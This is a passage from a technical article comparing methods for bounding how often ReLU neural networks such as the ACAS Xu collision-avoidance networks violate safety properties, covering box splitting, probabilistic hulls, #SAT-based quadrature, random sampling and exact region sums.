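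For discrete inputs, the simplest alternative is to run the network on every possible combination of input values. In tests on census data, using networks with ten hidden units, this was faster than box splitting for problems with up to three inputs. Box splitting was faster with four inputs, which have 38,000 combinations. It solved the seven-input problem in under 30 minutes but ran out of time after an hour on the eight-input problem, which has 2.4 billion combinations.

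The running time of box splitting hardly depended on the number of hidden units, even for a four-input network with 10,000 hidden units. A random network of that size would have about 4 × 10¹⁴ regions in a continuous input space by the Nⁿ/n! estimate, far too many to list. But the larger networks were no more accurate on this task, so their decision boundaries may have been no more complicated, and box splitting could be slower on a harder task.

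### Fitting boxes to the boundary

Li and colleagues try to place the cuts better. Their "probabilistic hulls" are boxes, or slanted boxes if the inputs are correlated. The program takes the undecided box with the largest probability and runs the network on random points inside it. If some outputs are safe and some are unsafe, it keeps mostly the points whose outputs are near the unsafe threshold. It then fits a regression tree, which cuts the box repeatedly so that the points in each piece have similar outputs, and checks each piece with CROWN.

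The samples only suggest where to cut, so an unlucky sample can make the search slower but can't make the limits wrong.

The comparison between the hull method and star-set enumeration with ProbStars used nine ACAS Xu networks with property 2 and Gaussian inputs. Both methods stopped refining pieces with a probability below 10⁻⁵. The hull method took 47 to 386 seconds on a graphics processor, and the star method took 145 to 747 seconds on CPU cores. The next table shows four of the networks, with the 2023 estimates from full star enumeration in the last column.

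| Network | Gap, hulls | Gap, filtered stars | Violation found, hulls | Violation found, filtered stars | Full enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2_2 | 6.8% | 8.8% | 0.84% | 1.96% | 3.5% |
| 2_9 | 4.6% | 12.0% | 0.006% | 0.026% | 0.10% |
| 3_7 | 7.6% | 8.6% | 0.011% | 0.23% | 0.40% |
| 4_1 | 3.8% | 8.4% | 0.005% | 0.10% | 0.23% |

The hulls left a smaller gap on all nine networks because they settled more of the safe inputs. But the stars found more of the violating probability on every network except 5_3, where both lower limits round to zero. On networks 3_7 and 4_1, the stars found over 20 times as much. We would expect this if the violating regions are small and slanted, because polytopes fit such regions exactly and boxes don't. However, the star limits rely on estimated probabilities, so only the hull limits are guaranteed.

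Li and colleagues also report that basic box splitting timed out after two hours on all nine networks. The timeouts mean only that some undecided boxes still had a probability above 10⁻⁵. The algorithm gives valid limits whenever it is stopped, and Boetius and colleagues got useful limits within a minute on similar problems, using a better splitting rule.

With nine inputs, even well-placed boxes leave wide gaps. On the rocket-landing networks, the hull method's gaps were 65, 26, 23 and 8 percentage points. The filtered stars did worse, but both methods left out pieces with a probability below 10⁻³. Full star enumeration took much longer but put the violation probabilities below one in ten million.

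Boxes also work for networks without linear regions, such as those that use the smooth tanh function instead of ReLU. The hull method handled nine tanh versions of the ACAS Xu networks, with gaps of 1.4% to 7.8%.

### Splitting on units

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) combines branch and bound with activation patterns. Its program splits on whether a unit is on or off, rather than on an input's range. After each split, CROWN-style bounds give two polytopes for each branch, one inside the set being measured and one containing it. Their probabilities are the branch's lower and upper bounds. If the program split on every undecided unit, the branches would be the linear regions and the answer would be exact, but it can stop much earlier.

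Wang and Tsiotras report that this works better than earlier methods for networks with a medium or large number of inputs. The drawback is that the program again has to compute probabilities of polytopes. They describe this as easy for Gaussian inputs, but a polytope defined by several inequalities generally requires the same numerical integration as StarV. For other distributions they suggest integration or random sampling, but with sampling the limits are no longer certain.

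### A grid sum from one Boolean formula

When a network has many inputs, a fine grid has too many points to evaluate one by one. *Fast Quadrature of Neural Networks via #SAT* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2026) instead computes the sum of the network's outputs over the whole grid by counting the solutions of one Boolean formula.

The grid has 2ᵐ midpoints along each of d inputs, so m bits per input identify a grid point. Once all the weights are scaled to whole numbers, the formula describes how to compute the output from these bits, using binary addition and multiplication. It also includes a whole-number variable t that must be at least 0 and less than the scaled output. A point with a scaled output of 7 allows seven values of t, so the number of solutions equals the sum of the scaled outputs over all grid points. If outputs can be negative, the formula first adds a constant to each.

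The average over the grid differs from the true average output by at most

(c₁ + … + c_d) / (4 × 4ᵐ)

where the c's come from multiplying the network's weight matrices together after replacing every weight with its absolute value. In the two-input example, c₁ and c₂ are both 2, so the error is at most 1/4ᵐ. With m = 1, the four midpoints have outputs 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Their average is 0.25, while the true average is 1/3, so the error of 1/12 is within the limit of 1/4.

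The number of grid points grows exponentially with m, but the formula's size grows only polynomially. The formula can still be large. For an ACAS Xu network with m = 10 and weights that are multiples of 2⁻³⁰, the paper's size estimate gives on the order of 100 million variables.

The experiments used much smaller networks whose outputs are zero except in a tiny part of the input space. Random sampling was given a similar amount of time.

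| Network | Counting: time | Counting: error | Sampling: time | Sampling: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 inputs, bump in a corner | 3.9 s | 1.5% | 5.1 s | 48% |
| 12 inputs, bump in a corner | 6.1 s | 24% | 7.5 s | 100% |
| 8 inputs, bump in the centre | 5.4 s | 46% | 6.0 s | 24% |

In the 12-input case, the grid had 2¹²⁰ points, and every sampling run returned zero. The bump occupies about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of the input space, so 134 million samples per run had almost no chance of hitting it. But this network has a single ReLU unit and two linear regions. The bump's region is a simplex with an exact volume of (1/2)¹²/12!, which adding up region volumes would give almost instantly.

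The method computes an average output, not a violation fraction. One could count unsafe grid points with a similar formula, but the error limit would not apply because the count jumps at the threshold. A ramp would avoid the jump, and two extra ReLU units are enough to build one. They can turn the output y into a score that rises from 0 to 1 as y goes from 0.4999 to 0.5. The average score is then an upper limit on the violation fraction, and a ramp from 0.5 to 0.5001 gives a lower limit in the same way. In the example, these limits would be about 0.00008 apart, and with m = 20 the grid error would add less than 0.0000001.

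Feischl and colleagues also derive a theoretical speed guarantee from an October 2026 OpenAI result that disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis and gives a faster way to count solutions. This also disproves the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies the ordinary one, so their 2025 proof that deterministic integration can't substantially beat the 1/√N error of random sampling no longer applies. For any fixed network, the error of the new method eventually shrinks faster than any power of the running time N.

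However, the guaranteed rate may beat 1/√N only when N is extremely large. Even for the two-unit example, N would have to exceed 2 to the power 2⁹⁰⁰⁰. The practical results come from an existing solution counter, not from this guarantee.

### How many random samples are enough

Random sampling needs only the ability to run the network. Suppose the violation probability is p and we draw N independent inputs. The share of unsafe outputs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error r, which is about 1/√(pN) when p is small. The number of samples needed is therefore

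N ≈ 1/(p r²)

This means collecting 1/r² violations, or 100 for a relative error of 10%. The table applies the formula to some of the probabilities estimated by star enumeration.

| Violation probability | Samples for 10% error | Samples for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (ACAS Xu 2_2) | 2,900 | 290,000 |
| 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ (ACAS Xu 1_6) | 11 million | 1.1 billion |
| 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ (rocket network 0) | 1.25 billion | 125 billion |
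| 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ (ACAS Xu 5_3) | 56 billion | 5.6 trillion |

At a million inputs per second, 11 million samples take 11 seconds, while StarV's enumeration of network 1_6 took 1,287 seconds. But for network 5_3, sampling would take over 15 hours, compared with seven minutes for star enumeration. The number of samples doesn't depend on the number of inputs, units or regions, so sampling remains practical for networks that no exact method can handle.

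Sampling can also support the claim that violations are rare. If N samples contain no violations, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, because a larger p would produce at least one violation more than 95% of the time. Three million samples without a violation therefore support a limit of one in a million, whereas proving the same limit requires exploring nearly all of the input space.

### What a confidence interval leaves open

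A 99% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in at least 99% of repetitions. Any single interval may miss the true value, and there is no way to tell from the result whether it has. If someone computes independent 99% intervals for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, the chance that at least one misses can be as high as 36%.

The stated confidence also assumes that the samples are independent and come from the right distribution. It can be wrong if someone keeps sampling until the result looks good, unless the method accounts for this. StarV's disagreement with random sampling on network 1_6 is hard to resolve partly because the sampling distribution is in doubt.

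Even a correct interval doesn't rule out violations, because a sample can miss rare ones. Ten million safe samples give an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁷ on the violation rate, but an attacker who can choose the inputs could still find and exploit any violations that remain.

### Where region sums still have an advantage

Exact region sums are most useful for ReLU networks with few inputs when the answer has to be precise. On ACAS Xu property 2, for example, box splitting left gaps of 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points on three networks after an hour, and ProVe_SLR needed at least four and a half hours for exact values. The star-set tool nnenum enumerated the same input box in under seven minutes for every network. By the earlier estimate, measuring the volumes would take no longer than the enumeration, so a region sum could give nearly exact violation fractions in minutes. The hardware differs, but probably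 not by enough to reverse the comparison.

Summing region volumes is also a better choice when violations are rare, if the network has few enough regions. Sampling takes ten times as long when the violation probability is ten times smaller, and boxes may never fit inside a thin violating region. The time to list the regions doesn't depend on how much of their volume is unsafe, although thin regions need careful arithmetic.

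A program can also reuse a stored list of regions when the unsafe threshold changes. It can reuse stored samples too, but the relative error of the estimate grows as violations become rarer. Box splitting has to refine its boxes around a new boundary each time.

The methods can also be combined. In the two-input example, the first row of the box table has eight decided squares and two undecided ones. Only one unit is on throughout each undecided square, so each square lies in a single linear region, and the violating part of each is a triangle of area 1/32. Adding both triangles to the 0.25 already found gives 0.3125. On larger networks, a program could likewise use boxes for the large areas that are clearly safe or unsafe and list regions only where the boundary passes through.
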